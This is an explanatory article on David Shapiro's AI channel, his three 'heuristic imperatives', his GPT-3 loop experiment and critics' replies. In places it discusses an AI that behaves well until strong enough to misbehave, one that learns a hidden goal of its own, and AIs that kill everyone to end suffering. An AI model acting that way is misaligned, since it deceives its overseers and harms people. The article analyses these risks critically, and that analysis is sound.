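# David Shapiro's AI YouTube channel and the "heuristic imperatives"

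## The channel, its maker and its audience

David Shapiro is an American commentator on artificial intelligence. He runs the YouTube channel @DaveShap, writes a Substack newsletter, and publishes code and books on GitHub. He came to AI from corporate IT, and his focus has since moved from programming with language models to the safety of advanced AI, and then to forecasts and economics. His main safety proposal is that AI systems should hold three standing aims, which he calls the heuristic imperatives: reduce suffering, increase prosperity and increase understanding in the universe. Shapiro put the channel's subscriber count at more than 170,000 in April 2025, the latest figure available.

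### Language models and the alignment problem

Most of the systems in Shapiro's videos are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and the later models behind ChatGPT. A language model takes in text and calculates how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. During training, engineers have the model make these predictions across an enormous body of writing and adjust its billions of internal numbers to reduce its errors. A model with only this training, called a foundation model, just continues text, so it may well follow a question with three more. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to answer questions.

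A prompt is the text that a user gives the model. Much early work with GPT-3 consisted of finding prompts that produced useful results, often by working around the model's limits. GPT-3 could take in only a few thousand words at a time, so a programmer who wanted to summarize a whole book had to split it into pieces, have the model summarize each piece, and then have it summarize the summaries. One of Shapiro's early videos is a tutorial on this problem.

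To fine-tune a model, the user collects examples of the behavior they want, perhaps several hundred questions with suitable answers, and continues the model's training on them. Unlike a prompt, which changes only the model's input, fine-tuning changes the model's internal numbers, so the new behavior persists from one prompt to the next.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. There is no agreed test for it, so a forecast of AGI is only as clear as its definition of the term. Shapiro titled an April 2025 video "You've All Been Defining AGI WRONG!" Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, usually means a system well beyond human ability.

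Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend, and keep pursuing them as it grows more capable. This is hard partly because people are bad at specifying exactly what they want, and a system that optimizes hard for a slightly wrong target can hit it while producing bad results for everyone concerned. A system that behaves well in tests may also behave differently once it has more power or meets circumstances its training did not cover.

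Shapiro gave his version of the problem in the forum post *Benevolent By Design is NOW AVAILABLE*, which announced his book on the three imperatives. He assumes that people will soon build machines smarter than themselves, and that every outside restraint on these machines will eventually fail. He concludes that the machine must hold to its principles of its own accord: "The best dog is the one who needs no leash." Many alignment researchers would share his worry about restraints. Acting on his conclusion is the hard part, because someone has to instill that commitment in the machine and find a way to check that it is there.

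### From IT infrastructure to AI

Shapiro told the hosts of London Futurist's *Post-labour economics, with David Shapiro* (2025) that he had spent two decades in technology, mainly in cloud automation. In a self-description that the blog beSpacific reproduced alongside one of his videos, he lists his fields as large-scale IT infrastructure, automation and virtualization (running many simulated computers on one physical machine). He says he became confident in virtualization in 2007 and reckons that the rest of the world took ten years to catch up. He now sees AI at the same point, with experts convinced and many businesses still doubtful. The comparison explains some of his confidence as a forecaster, though being right early about virtualization is weak evidence that he is right about AI.

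He had tinkered with AI on and off since 2009, according to the same self-description. That changed with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 317*, Shapiro recalls thinking at the time that AI would inevitably kill everyone unless enough capable people worked to prevent it, a belief he now considers naive. He began fine-tuning GPT-2 and then GPT-3 as his contribution. In early 2023 he left his day job to work on AI full time. By then or soon after, he had written three books on cognitive architectures, which combine a language model with other parts, such as memory and planning, so that it can act over longer periods. He gave the books away on GitHub and sold them in paperback. He also said he was building an AI start-up, which he did not name.

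None of these accounts includes a job at an AI laboratory. Shapiro learned about language models by prompting and fine-tuning ones that other people had built. That experience was fairly uncommon in 2021 or 2022, but it differs from training frontier models or studying their internal workings.

### The channel from 2022 to 2026

Shapiro told London Futurist in January 2025 that he started the channel because he needed somewhere to share his work on alignment, automation and cognitive architectures. He said the career change that led to it came four or five years before the conversation. The channel therefore launched between about 2020 and 30 May 2022, the date of the tutorial "Recursively summarize text of any length with GPT-3". That tutorial is the earliest video in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Artificial Intelligence Masterclass*, which indexes a feed where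 followers repost the channel's videos as audio.

The early videos were for people who wanted to build things. Shapiro also used the channel to publish *Benevolent by Design* as an audiobook, chapter by chapter. Other alignment proposals followed the book, including the ACE framework, a six-layer design for AI agents, and the GATO framework, a plan to spread the imperatives from individual models to world institutions.

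Shapiro covered a wider range of topics once he was working full time. In March 2023 he was posting a series on writing a novel with ChatGPT, and in April he spent nearly an hour on how close engineers were to building robots like those in the television series *Westworld*. In November 2023 he released "Post AGI Economics", a video that grew out of a talk at Clemson University and the questions students asked there. In his July 2025 essay *Understanding Post-Labor Economics in Six Easy Steps*, Shapiro says it became the most popular video he had made, but he advises readers not to watch it because it is "horribly out of date".

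By the summer of 2024 the channel had become close to a daily commentary. Shapiro posted at least fifteen videos in August, ranging from about seven minutes to over fifty, on departures from OpenAI, Meta's release of a new open model, rumors about coming products, and policy. On 14 August he called a pause in AI development "a spectacularly bad idea", and two days later he announced "I'm an accelerationist", meaning someone who wants AI research to go faster. His position had changed greatly since fear first brought him into the field, but he still discussed the danger, and a week later he spent 27 minutes making the best case he could for the view that superintelligence might kill everyone.

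His view of how fast AI was progressing also swung. In videos from June and July 2024, he said AI was slowing down. That July, Future Tech Stories' *David Shapiro Was Talking AGI in September 2024 and Now Transformative AI* (2024) described how far he had retreated from his forecast that AGI would arrive by September. On 1 February 2025, he posted "The Acceleration Is Still Accelerating".

At some point after leaving his corporate job, Shapiro announced in an undated video that he was giving up AI. According to *I'm quitting AI*, Video Highlight's machine-written summary of the video, he felt that working in AI had become pointless, trusted the many capable people already working on its problems, and planned to devote himself to writing. He was considering deleting the channel but did not intend to leave YouTube, where he had a second channel about writing.

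He gave a fuller explanation on The Jim Rutt Show. He said that AI safety had filled up with people who, in his opinion, had no relevant education or experience, and that universities, governments and the leading laboratories had begun to take the matter seriously enough that he had nothing left to add. He then spent about a year looking for a new focus before he settled on economics. In practice, he gave up alignment research but kept talking about AI. Personal Learnings' *David Shapiro*, a third-party index of his newsletter, lists at least one issue for every month from March 2024 to June 2026.

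Video Highlight's *David Shapiro* lists ten YouTube videos from the six weeks between 19 January and 3 March 2025. Many of the titles now included a deadline. Shapiro promised AGI on every phone by 2026, said human work would last seven more years, and in April predicted that superintelligence would be fully autonomous by 2027. In May he began a lecture series on post-labor economics, his account of how people could earn a living once machines do most paid work. He told London Futurist that his audience's questions had led him from how to align machines to how to align humanity, and so into history, philosophy, geopolitics and economics.

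From the middle of 2025, Shapiro made his main argument in the newsletter. In July he published a six-part series on post-labor economics, about 250 pages long, and a two-hour interview on the same ideas. On 30 December he announced Labor/Zero, a movement to abolish the need for human labor. Most of the evidence of his activity in 2026 also comes from the newsletter. Its page of economics posts, *Post-Labor Economics*, has seven pieces from the first half of January 2026, one with a 23-minute recording, and a crowdfunding appeal from April. In May, Shapiro (2026) argued in *How the Post-Labor Economy Is Building Itself* that the change he had forecast was already under way in the labor market.

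### Who watches, and who pays

The videos' subjects suggest who watches them. A tutorial on summarizing text with GPT-3 suits programmers and hobbyists, and a series on novel-writing suits novelists. The later material draws people who worry about their jobs. Shapiro told The Jim Rutt Show that one of the biggest questions audiences ask public speakers on AI is what will happen to their own work and families, and that some of those who ask are angry with the speaker.

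A few followers have described themselves in public. In *The END of Human Jobs?*, Sara introduces Shapiro to listeners of the technology podcast Polyweb as someone whose YouTube videos she has long enjoyed. *Why Post-Labor Economics Should Be on Every Investor's Radar*, from Mandy's World, is by a former banker who heard him on another podcast and began to rethink an investment strategy. Johannsen's *The End of Work for a Paycheck* describes being tired of headlines about collapse and finding a more hopeful account of automation in Shapiro's essays. None of the three came to him for code. All of them have their own newsletters, so they are not a representative sample of 170,000 people.

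The volunteers who run the audio feed belong to a more committed group. They attach the same list of "core ideas" to every episode, even a coding lesson from 2022. The list includes the three imperatives, post-labor economics and two of Shapiro's philosophical themes.

Hope may have drawn Johannsen, but Shapiro reported in March 2025 that gloomy posts did far better with his readers than constructive ones, according to the summary in Personal Learnings. He had posted both kinds as an experiment, and he blamed the result on his audience's bias toward bad news, which he said also rewards people who preach AI doom. Figures from the newsletter fit the pattern. A post of 1 May 2026, in which he warns that the truth is "much darker" than a permanent underclass, had 388 likes, while the eleven other posts on the same page had a median of 33. One post is weak evidence, but the incentive Shapiro describes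 in his opponents also applies to him, and his video titles from 2025 are much more attention-grabbing than those from 2022.

Shapiro earns money from his newsletter, a paid community and paperback sales of his books. Reletter's *David Shapiro’s Substack*, a page of newsletter statistics from mid-2026, lists 306 issues in three years and "hundreds" of paid subscribers. Most posts are free, with an occasional one for paying subscribers. Shapiro also promotes the New Era Pathfinders, a paid community on the platform Skool. Video Highlight reproduces the channel's invitation, which offers members lessons in AI and in dealing with people, and contact with others planning for the same upheaval.

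The largest show of support on record is the Labor/Zero campaign on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. *AI Just Made Your Job Obsolete*, an admiring post on a software vendor's blog, reports that the campaign had raised five times its goal from more than 1,000 backers by 14 April 2026. Shapiro called it "massively successful" that day, with 48 hours to go. The number of backers is a better measure of support than the multiple, which means little without the size of the goal. Even if they all came from YouTube, a thousand backers would be about one in 170 of the channel's subscribers.

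## The heuristic imperatives and Shapiro's tests of them

Shapiro had already settled on the three aims, which he called "core objective functions", in *Natural Language Cognitive Architecture* (14 July 2021), a design for a thinking machine built around a language model. One inspiration was Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, whose standing purpose was to become more human. Shapiro made the full argument for the aims in *Benevolent by Design*, a 170-page paperback that Barnes & Noble dates to 26 February 2022. Its subtitle, *Six words to safeguard humanity*, refers to the aims themselves, "reduce suffering, increase prosperity, increase understanding".

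### The argument of *Benevolent by Design*

In the preview he posted with *[BOOK] Benevolent By Design is NOW AVAILABLE*, Shapiro starts by describing an arms race between nations to build a machine that can plan better than any general and invent better than any engineer. He says the first to succeed will have a large say in how the machine thinks. Since he expects every restraint on it to fail, he thinks humanity has only one chance to get the machine's principles right.

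Shapiro thinks simple machines such as microwaves can remain tools. In his view, only machines that match and then surpass people would need to hold themselves to account and keep correcting themselves indefinitely.

Even a restraint that eventually fails could be useful, since it may give people time to find out what the machine's goals are. Self-correction is a weak point in the argument, because a machine can correct itself only against its own interpretation of a principle. If it has misinterpreted "suffering", its corrections will keep repeating the mistake. If humanity really has only one attempt, someone has to find that mistake before the machine is free to act on it.

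### The three aims and their wording

On the *Official homepage for the Raven AGI project*, Shapiro explains why Raven, an assistant he was building on GPT-3, needs three aims. He writes that all living things avoid suffering. Raven cannot suffer, so he gives it a mandate to reduce suffering in place of the feeling. He also sees that this mandate alone leads to a world without life, because such a world has no suffering.

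The prosperity aim is meant to block that conclusion. Shapiro uses the word broadly, to cover a bird's nest as well as a person's house, and he includes nature because people cannot prosper without it. Understanding is the only aim that applies to Raven itself, which is not alive but can learn. It is also another reason not to kill anyone, since each death destroys what that person knew and could have taught.

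Shapiro requires every action Raven takes to satisfy all three aims. Raven could not kill everyone to end suffering, for example, because that would fail on prosperity. Read strictly, the rule also forbids many ordinary good acts, such as pulling a rotten tooth, which reduces suffering but may not add to anyone's understanding.

Shapiro's followers offer a looser rule in GATO Framework's *Heuristic Imperatives*, under which an AI should pursue all three aims at once and balance them, as people balance their own needs. This rule permits a visit to the dentist. But it also lets a large enough gain under one aim outweigh a loss under another, so the rule alone no longer excludes extermination. Whether extermination is excluded depends on how much weight each aim gets, and the followers assign no weights.

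The wording was final by the time Shapiro, Li and colleagues published *Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities* (2023). They treat the aims as unranked principles, and they chose "reduce" and "increase" over "minimize" and "maximize" to avoid absolutes and leave room for trade-offs. A machine told to reduce suffering has succeeded once there is less of it, whereas one told to minimize suffering has more to do as long as any remains. But "reduce" doesn't specify when the machine should stop. The followers' page also blurs the distinction by explaining "reduce suffering" as guiding AI systems to "minimize harm".

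The phrase "in the universe" sets the scope of the aims. An earlier version had "for all living things" after the first two aims and "for all intelligent entities, including myself" after the third. Shapiro and colleagues say the new phrase encourages a universal view of morality. They also say experiments show that nuanced wording is crucial for language models, but they cite none.

Shapiro also changed the name. In the forum thread *What is a heuristic imperative?*, he said he was slowly dropping the term "objective function" because it was inaccurate and vague. In machine learning, an objective function is a number that training pushes up or down, such as a model's rate of error, and nobody has such a number for suffering. The new name is more accurate, since a heuristic is a rule of thumb and an imperative is a duty. It also implies less certainty, because rules of thumb sometimes fail.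 A reader in the thread complained that "suffering" and "prosperity" were still undefined. The reply, that GPT-4 had a far more nuanced understanding of the subject than either of them, leaves the meaning of the rules to the kind of system they are meant to govern.

### The fine-tuned model of 2021

Shapiro's first working version was a fine-tuned copy of Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and its name includes the date 23 October 2021. He published the training data on GitHub, under the username daveshap, in *Core Objective Functions*. There he described the aims as "the solution to the Control Problem", an older name for the problem of keeping a superior machine under control.

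The user gives this model a description of any situation, followed by the name of one aim. The model should then describe the situation in terms of that aim and suggest possible causes and remedies. In one example, a message from someone who does not know how to apply to college is followed by "Reduce suffering:". The sample answer identifies the person's confusion as the suffering, suggests that they may be the first in their family to go to college, and recommends asking relatives, teachers or a counselor.

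When a forum member asked about the project in the thread *Can I fine-tune GPT-3 for tweet generation for use as synthetic data?*, Shapiro gave a simpler example, in which a small child is crying over a dropped ice cream. Under "reduce suffering", the model should generate a suggestion to comfort the child and buy another ice cream, or to explain that accidents happen and people learn from them and move on. Shapiro wrote this answer himself to show what he was aiming for.

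In the complete design, a program submits the same situation twice more, once for prosperity and once for understanding. It then adds the answers to a body of text that the chatbot reads before it replies. Shapiro calls this text the corpus and thinks of it as the chatbot's internal thoughts. If the corpus already contains advice to comfort the child, the chatbot is more likely to write something kind.

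In *[VIDEO] Implementing Core Objective Functions for safe, benevolent, and trustworthy AGI*, Shapiro says the added text pushes a chatbot toward good behavior. This is weaker than a veto, because he describes no step that stops a bad reply, and the chatbot can ignore the advice as it can any other text. The aims also belong to a second model that advises the first, which is far from a machine that wants to hold itself to account.

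Shapiro was frank about the project's difficulties, calling it "half-baked" when he gave the ice cream example. He had begun by labeling situations true or false according to whether they contained suffering, but had abandoned this as a false start. He had also found that the right answer depends on who will act, because advice to a person about their own distress is very different from a plan for a powerful AI. In the later video announcement he reported early success, gave a demonstration, and suggested that the model would make a chatbot disagree with a user who wanted to build a weapon. He added that the dataset was limited and needed "a lot of help". The announcement gives no figures on how often the model answered well. A related chatbot for the messaging service Discord, which would combine the three answers into one reply, still needed its own training data when Shapiro wrote out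 the steps.

### Two later designs

Shapiro's plan for reinforcement learning was closer to the spirit of the book. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's internal numbers to make rewarded outputs more likely, so it could in principle change the model's default behavior instead of just giving it instructions. He proposed using two models as judges. One would mark whether an output fits the imperatives, yes or no, and the other would pick the better of two outputs.

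The work would have three phases. Shapiro and his collaborators would first write training examples for the judges, then try the resulting models on well-known test prompts. Finally, the judges would label fresh material for training new models, and the cycle would repeat. Shapiro thought his judges could also supervise other systems that had never learned the imperatives. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles, also uses a model as a judge.

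In a cycle like this, the judges can pass on their mistakes. If the yes-or-no judge approves answers because they sound compassionate, the next model learns to sound compassionate, and its output may train the next judge. Shapiro recognized the related problem that a model may learn an easier substitute for its intended goal. He proposed using many models with different jobs, so that no single one could mislead the whole system. This works when the models make different mistakes, but models trained on the same examples will tend to make the same ones. He presented all this as future work and reported no results with it.

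The 2023 paper presents the ACE framework, which Shapiro developed with three colleagues at Clemson University's Human-AI Empowerment Lab. The framework divides an agent into six layers. The top, aspirational layer holds the agent's principles. The layers below it handle strategy, knowledge of the agent's own abilities, planning, choosing tasks and carrying them out. Each layer directs the one beneath it, and information travels back up so the top layer can check for departures from its principles.

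Those principles form a written constitution. The imperatives come first, then secondary frameworks such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, then a mission statement for the particular agent. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot named Jeeves has a mission to serve a family and put the family's interests above all else. If the family gave an order that conflicted with the imperatives, Jeeves would politely refuse and explain why.

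Shapiro and colleagues keep the constitution in plain text so that people can read it and many different models can use it. They also warn that training values into a model can leave it with hidden goals that differ from the intended ones. These are sensible engineering reasons, but the design departs from both the reinforcement learning plan and the book. The agent behaves well because one part of it supervises the others, and in the book's terms that internal supervision is still a leash.

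They also place the imperatives above human rights. In their view, universal principles underpin those rights, and a system that always puts human needs first sets people against the nature they live in. They do not discuss the risk that an agent built this way could set aside a person's rights whenever it judged that doing so would reduce suffering overall, even though rights exist largely to protect people from that kind of calculation.

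Shapiro and colleagues state that nobody has yet implemented the full design. They had also not yet carried out the proposed evaluation, which would use simulated attacks, mathematical proofs and user surveys. Jeeves is imaginary, as is the paper's other example, a video-game character named Bob who wants a large family. The public code project, *ACE Framework*, lists possible uses from personal assistants to robots like WALL-E, but gives no results from any of them. A software directory dates the last activity on daveshap's *ACE_Framework* to 17 March 2024. Of the three designs, Shapiro is known to have built a central part of only the first, the fine-tuned model.

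### The GPT-3 loop experiment

Shapiro tested the imperatives more directly in *AGI Alignment Experiments*. The write-up is undated, but the experiment most likely dates from 2022, after the book came out. He posted the write-up after announcing the book, and a topic list in the forum thread *Now Available* shows that the announcement was up by 20 April 2022. In a follow-up, he compared GPT-NeoX-20B with text-davinci-002, two models from the first half of 2022.

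Shapiro wanted to know where a language model's "thoughts" would go if it kept reading and extending them. He began with three agent models, his term for short texts that give a language model an identity and goals. In each one, the model is Raven, an AGI with global presence that can do anything. One gives Raven the imperatives, in the older wording with "for all living things". Another gives it a single goal, to maximize the future freedom of action for humans, which he took from the scientist Alex Wissner-Gross. In the last, Raven has no hard goals and can do anything it wishes.

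Each run went through 20 generations. In each generation, a program summarized everything produced so far, put the agent model and the summary into a prompt that ended "The following are my thoughts:", and had GPT-3 continue for up to 256 tokens, or about 190 words. Shapiro tried every agent model on the foundation version and an instruction-tuned version of DaVinci, the largest GPT-3 model. The six runs ended as follows.

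| Agent model | Foundation model, generation 20 | Instruction-tuned model, generation 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The imperatives | A proposal to drop prosperity, then one sentence over and over | A short list of rights, including life, liberty and dignity |
| Maximize human freedom of action | Notes on building a simple AGI, then a description of a novel | Advice on better predictions through machine learning |
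| No goal | Complaints about a badly written story | A resolution to help others and make a difference |

Shapiro concluded that only the imperatives kept the foundation model stable. He called the agent model with the imperatives "intrinsically stable" and claimed that they create a self-stabilizing system even in models without alignment training. He judged the freedom goal unstable and compared the run with no goal to grandiose narcissism.

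The samples he published do differ. The imperatives run stayed on AI and ethics. The freedom run had turned into a film script by generation 7, with Raven holding out its hand to a character called R-0037, and into a book review by generation 17. In the run with no goal, the text included boasts of vast intelligence and eternal memory.

But the imperatives run kept to its subject without keeping to its goals. By generation 7, its output included speculation that an AGI might be indifferent to suffering. Generation 11 was about how a good AGI could turn bad, and generation 17 was inconsistent about whether AGI would be hostile. Shapiro called this run stable, but its last generation included a proposal that the third goal "should not mention prosperity at all". Prosperity is the main safeguard he relies on to stop "reduce suffering" from ending in extermination. The rest of the output was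 repetition, which was a common fault in models of that period and is not evidence about values either way.

He also ran each combination only once. GPT-3 chooses words partly by chance, and the loop feeds every choice back in, so an early accident can shape a whole run. In the freedom run, the first generation happened to introduce a technology for altering genes, which was still there in generation 20 as part of the novel's plot. The run with no goal opened with a plan to revive Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, and was still producing text praising newsgroups ten generations later. If the agent model made no difference and one of the three foundation runs happened to stay on topic, there would be a one in three chance that it was the imperatives run.

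Shapiro could have dealt with this by repeating each run many times, or by measuring stability with something other than his own opinion, such as scores from readers who did not know which agent model they were looking at. He also needed to compare the imperatives with three arbitrary goals, because the imperatives are longer than the other two agent models and give GPT-3 more to write about.

Shapiro never defines "stable", and his conclusions seem to conflict. He writes that the imperatives alone produced stable results on the foundation model, but soon afterward he writes that the foundation model did not converge with any agent model and is intrinsically unstable in loops. Perhaps he means that the run with the imperatives stayed on its subject without settling on an answer. That would make his conclusions consistent, but it is a much smaller finding than a self-stabilizing system.

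The instruction-tuned runs are harder to reconcile with his case for the imperatives. With no goal, that model wrote about using its talents to help others, and Shapiro himself described the result as generally benign or benevolent. This was apparently due mainly to the instruction training. With the imperatives, the model soon settled on a list of rights, and by generation 20 the words "suffering", "prosperity" and "understanding" had all disappeared from it. The list is pleasant enough, but it does not match what the agent model required. The freedom goal led to a preoccupation with forecasting, and its first generation described Raven as extending its global presence to connect more data.

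In August 2021, a forum member had asked Shapiro why he was using the base versions of Curie and DaVinci instead of the instruct versions. After the experiment, he agreed that instruction-tuned models were more stable and benign. But he suggested that foundation models might be better for long, open-ended tasks, because instruction-tuned models were repetitive and could get stuck.

All six runs recorded only what GPT-3 wrote when a prompt told it that it was Raven. The model had no task and no incentive to break a principle, so the experiment could not show whether a machine smarter than its makers would hold itself to account. Shapiro called for more complex tests, with several agents and simulated worlds. When a reader asked why he had stopped at 20 generations, he replied that this was enough to demonstrate the principle and had already taken more than 800 calls to GPT-3. In the follow-up,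 he found that GPT-NeoX-20B and text-davinci-002 had similar failings and could not engage with more sophisticated goals.

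## How alignment researchers and followers responded

Shapiro's proposal attracted little criticism, and most of it came from forum comments, mainly on LessWrong, a site where professional alignment researchers and amateurs argue about the risks of AI. One user there had heard nobody else discuss the heuristic imperatives and asked what the consensus on them was. Two people replied after watching one of Shapiro's videos. Both thought he knew the field's main ideas but was too optimistic. One of them, who reported working in AI strategy and governance, planned to read some of his papers. In another thread, *Use these three heuristic imperatives to solve alignment*, a follower wrote that Shapiro "seems to have figured it out" and asked readers what could go wrong.

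Liron Shapira gave Shapiro more time than any other named critic did. He hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and belongs to PauseAI, a volunteer group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Doom Debates* lists two episodes about Shapiro from August 2024, totaling just over two hours. In the second, Shapira answers Shapiro's response to the first. Shapira puts the chance of catastrophe from AI at 50% and describes his own original contribution to safety research as small. A podcast host and a few commenters do not represent alignment researchers as a whole, who seem never to have given a collective verdict.

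### A universe without people

One reader answered the follower's question: "AI is prosperous and all-knowing. No people, hence zero suffering." Shapiro had argued that a machine could not kill everyone to end suffering, because the dead do not prosper. The reader's scenario is a harder case than the one Shapiro had prepared for, because the machine prospers in place of people.

The final wording does not rule this out, though the older wording would have, because it limited prosperity to living things. The GATO Framework's *Axiomatic Alignment*, a guide from Shapiro's followers, loosens the aim further by suggesting that prosperity for an AGI might mean efficient function and system health. Shapiro also argued that each death destroys knowledge, but that gives a machine little reason to spare people whose knowledge it already has.

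Neither Shapiro nor his followers give a rule for how the three aims balance one another. The guide does offer nine further principles that a machine should be able to work out from those aims, including liberty, consent, privacy and truth. A rule of consent would protect people well, since hardly anyone would agree to extermination. But the guide bases the need for consent on the harm that consent prevents, so a machine that was sure it could act painlessly and with good results would have no reason, on those grounds, to ask. The case for privacy is even weaker, because a machine could increase its understanding by reading everyone's letters.

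The scenario is less worrying if the machine takes words in their ordinary sense. A language model learns English from people, few of whom would call a universe of thriving computers and no humans prosperous. Shapiro's side relied on this point in *What is a heuristic imperative?*, which appealed to GPT-4 in reply to a reader who thought the aims were so vague that any politician could endorse them "yet do nothing".

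That reply was glib, but there is a good argument for it. *Constitutional AI Alignment* (2026), by an alignment researcher, responds to an old warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, that no wish is safe if it is smaller than an entire human morality. The paper argues that a model trained on tens of trillions of tokens of human writing already has a detailed picture of human morality, in many cultural versions, so a written instruction only has to point to the right part of what the model knows. In Anthropic's early research, even a phrase as short as "as harmless and ethical as possible" worked surprisingly well.

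If this is right, six words could strongly influence a model's behavior, but they refer to subjects on which people disagree. An economist and an ecologist may mean different things by prosperity, and the model has been trained on the writing of both. Three unranked aims will also often conflict, and the same researcher warns that a capable model has some freedom to decide how to resolve conflicts between principles.

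GPT-4's judgment also depended on how the question was framed. A commenter pasted the follower's post into GPT-4 and found that the model could explain the plan's problems, at least superficially, when the user asked for them instead of asking why the plan was fine. It would be risky to let a model like that decide what its own instructions mean.

### Understanding and caring

One commenter who had watched Shapiro's video called the ethical understanding of language models "a small ray of hope", but added that understanding is not the same as caring. This point applies the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. A machine could understand "suffering" exactly as its makers do without having the goal of reducing it, just as a good fraudster can understand what will hurt a victim without caring.

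Shapiro's side answers with axiomatic alignment, the idea that people and an AGI could agree on a few basic principles and cooperate on that basis, even if they otherwise wanted different things. The principles restate the imperatives as beliefs that suffering is bad and that prosperity and understanding are good. His followers give two accounts of how a machine would come to hold these beliefs, and the two are hard to reconcile.

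In the guide, the machine discovers the principles for itself because they are useful. The main examples are energy and knowledge. Every machine needs power, and understanding the world makes almost any goal easier to reach. Alignment researchers agree, but they usually treat this as a reason for concern. They call it instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as energy, resources and their own continued operation. Two parties who need electricity share an interest in producing more of it, but they can still fight over who gets it.

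Usefulness also gives a machine no reason to care about suffering. The guide acknowledges that an AGI may be unable to suffer, in which case it would gain nothing for itself from a world with less pain. The guide also acknowledges that agreement on all these principles "does not guarantee cooperation".

The other account is in the followers' main plan, GATO Framework, which proposes training models on large, varied public datasets until they treat the imperatives as fundamental truths. This is more promising, because training does change how models behave. But it assumes what the commenter doubted, that a model that learns to produce ethical text thereby comes to care about ethics, and training on more ethical text does not settle that doubt.

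Shapira took up much of this on his podcast. His first episode has a chapter of about three minutes on axiomatic alignment. The second covers instrumental convergence and corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. By Shapira's account, Shapiro was optimistic that a superintelligent AI would come to share human values on its own. Another chapter is about whether curiosity would make an AI value humans, which bears directly on the aim of increasing understanding. Curiosity might well lead a machine to keep some people alive, but it might not benefit them much, just as biologists' curiosity about mice does little for the mice in their laboratories.

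### Principles in a prompt and principles in training

One reader of the follower's post thought the imperatives were a reasonable starting point for present-day AI and good candidates for a "constitutional AI", but "thoroughly insufficient". The reader worried about adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a model fail even though it handles almost all similar inputs correctly. Training shapes a model's behavior on the cases it covers but leaves gaps between them, and someone who looks for a gap can often find one. So even a perfect description of human values in English might not produce acceptable behavior in every case.

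Shapiro's closest answer is his plan to use many models with different jobs, which fails when the models share a blind spot. His followers propose adding more varied training data, mainly as a remedy for mesa-optimization, in which a model learns a goal of its own that happened to score well during training. Varied data is good practice and closes some gaps, but an attacker needs only one of the gaps that remain, and this method cannot show how many there are.

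Constitutional AI, the method this reader had in mind, shares that weakness, but it does much more than put principles in a prompt. Principles in a prompt are only text the model reads, so later text can lead the model away from them, and they stop affecting it once someone removes them. Shapiro's GPT-3 loop experiment tested the imperatives only as text in a prompt.

With Constitutional AI, the developer also starts by writing down principles. A model uses them to judge possible responses, for instance by choosing the more harmless and ethical one, and reinforcement learning then rewards responses like the preferred ones. If this works, the model behaves that way by default, even when its prompt doesn't include the principles. Shapiro's untested plan for reinforcement learning had the same purpose.

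Anthropic has since moved away from short lists. The current constitution for Claude, its family of models, leaked in November 2025, and Anthropic published it in January 2026. It is about 22,000 words long and explains the reasons for many of its provisions. In a passage that *Constitutional AI Alignment* reproduces, Anthropic says Claude uses the document to produce training material, including relevant conversations, responses that fit its values and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic can then train later models on this material.

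The explanations are partly meant for situations nobody foresaw, since a model given the reason for a rule is more likely to apply it sensibly to a new case. Shapiro gives his reasons in a book, but a model given only the three aims has to infer those reasons.

There is some evidence that this kind of training lasts. In *Open Character Training*, a paper described in *Constitutional AI Alignment*, Sharan Maiya, Henning Bartsch and colleagues defined a personality through a list of statements such as "I prioritize the good of humanity over my own interests." They trained a model to show that personality by default and found that the model was hard to divert to another. That is a clear advance on a prompt. But the list could presumably describe an unpleasant character just as well, so the result depends on the principles chosen.

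Claude's constitution tells it to treat the question of its own moral status as unresolved. *Constitutional AI Alignment* reports that it was "quite easy" to talk Claude out of its uncertainty about whether it is functionally conscious, and that other alignment researchers have found the same. The report is informal and gives no success rate, and giving up a philosophical position is much less serious than agreeing to cause harm. It is still evidence that a model may not hold to the principles its makers write down, even though Anthropic has put far more work into its principles than Shapiro and his volunteers could put into theirs.

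The same researcher is more concerned about future systems capable enough to reason about how much of their principles is negotiable. Tests on a weaker model cannot show what such a system would conclude. For now, the reader's suggestion seems about right that the imperatives could serve as three principles in a longer document, which could also include guidance for when they conflict.

### Safety in numbers

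Shapiro expects a world with many AI systems and does not rely entirely on getting any single model right. He hopes that the strategic incentives described by game theory will favor systems that follow his principles. His followers designed a plan around this hope, in which aligned systems would form networks, use the imperatives as part of a shared voting procedure on a blockchain, and together exclude or shut down systems that misbehave.

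The LessWrong commenter who worked in governance objected that having many AI systems does not mean having many *leading* ones. If training costs keep rising, fewer organizations will be able to afford the best models, and the rest may be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4. The other commenter expected one system to pull ahead suddenly. Either way, a network of weaker machines would have little control over the strongest one.

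The second commenter argued that humanity would probably become collateral damage in a conflict between AIs, even evenly matched ones, because a system willing to sacrifice everything else for a simple goal has an edge over one with more to protect. The governance worker added that game theory's predictions hold only under its assumptions, and that real people often don't behave as the theory predicts. This commenter preferred that very few organizations have powerful AI, under international supervision, which is close to the opposite of Shapiro's plan.

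Shapiro could turn out to be right about how many organizations will be able to compete, which is an empirical question. Even if he is, his network has a problem because its members need a way to tell which systems are aligned. A blockchain can record how each system voted but not why. A system that behaved well until it was strong enough to misbehave would pass every check. If most members had picked up the same fault from similar training data, they might vote to expel the one that lacked it.

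At least one prominent researcher now has a related hope. David "davidad" Dalrymple until recently directed Safeguarded AI, a British government program that aims to make AI safe through mathematical proof. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), Dalrymple explains why he has cut his estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe to 5% and turned to coalitions of aligned AIs and to moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. His change of mind makes the general idea harder to dismiss, but it isn't evidence for Shapiro's three aims in particular.

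### GATO and other volunteer projects

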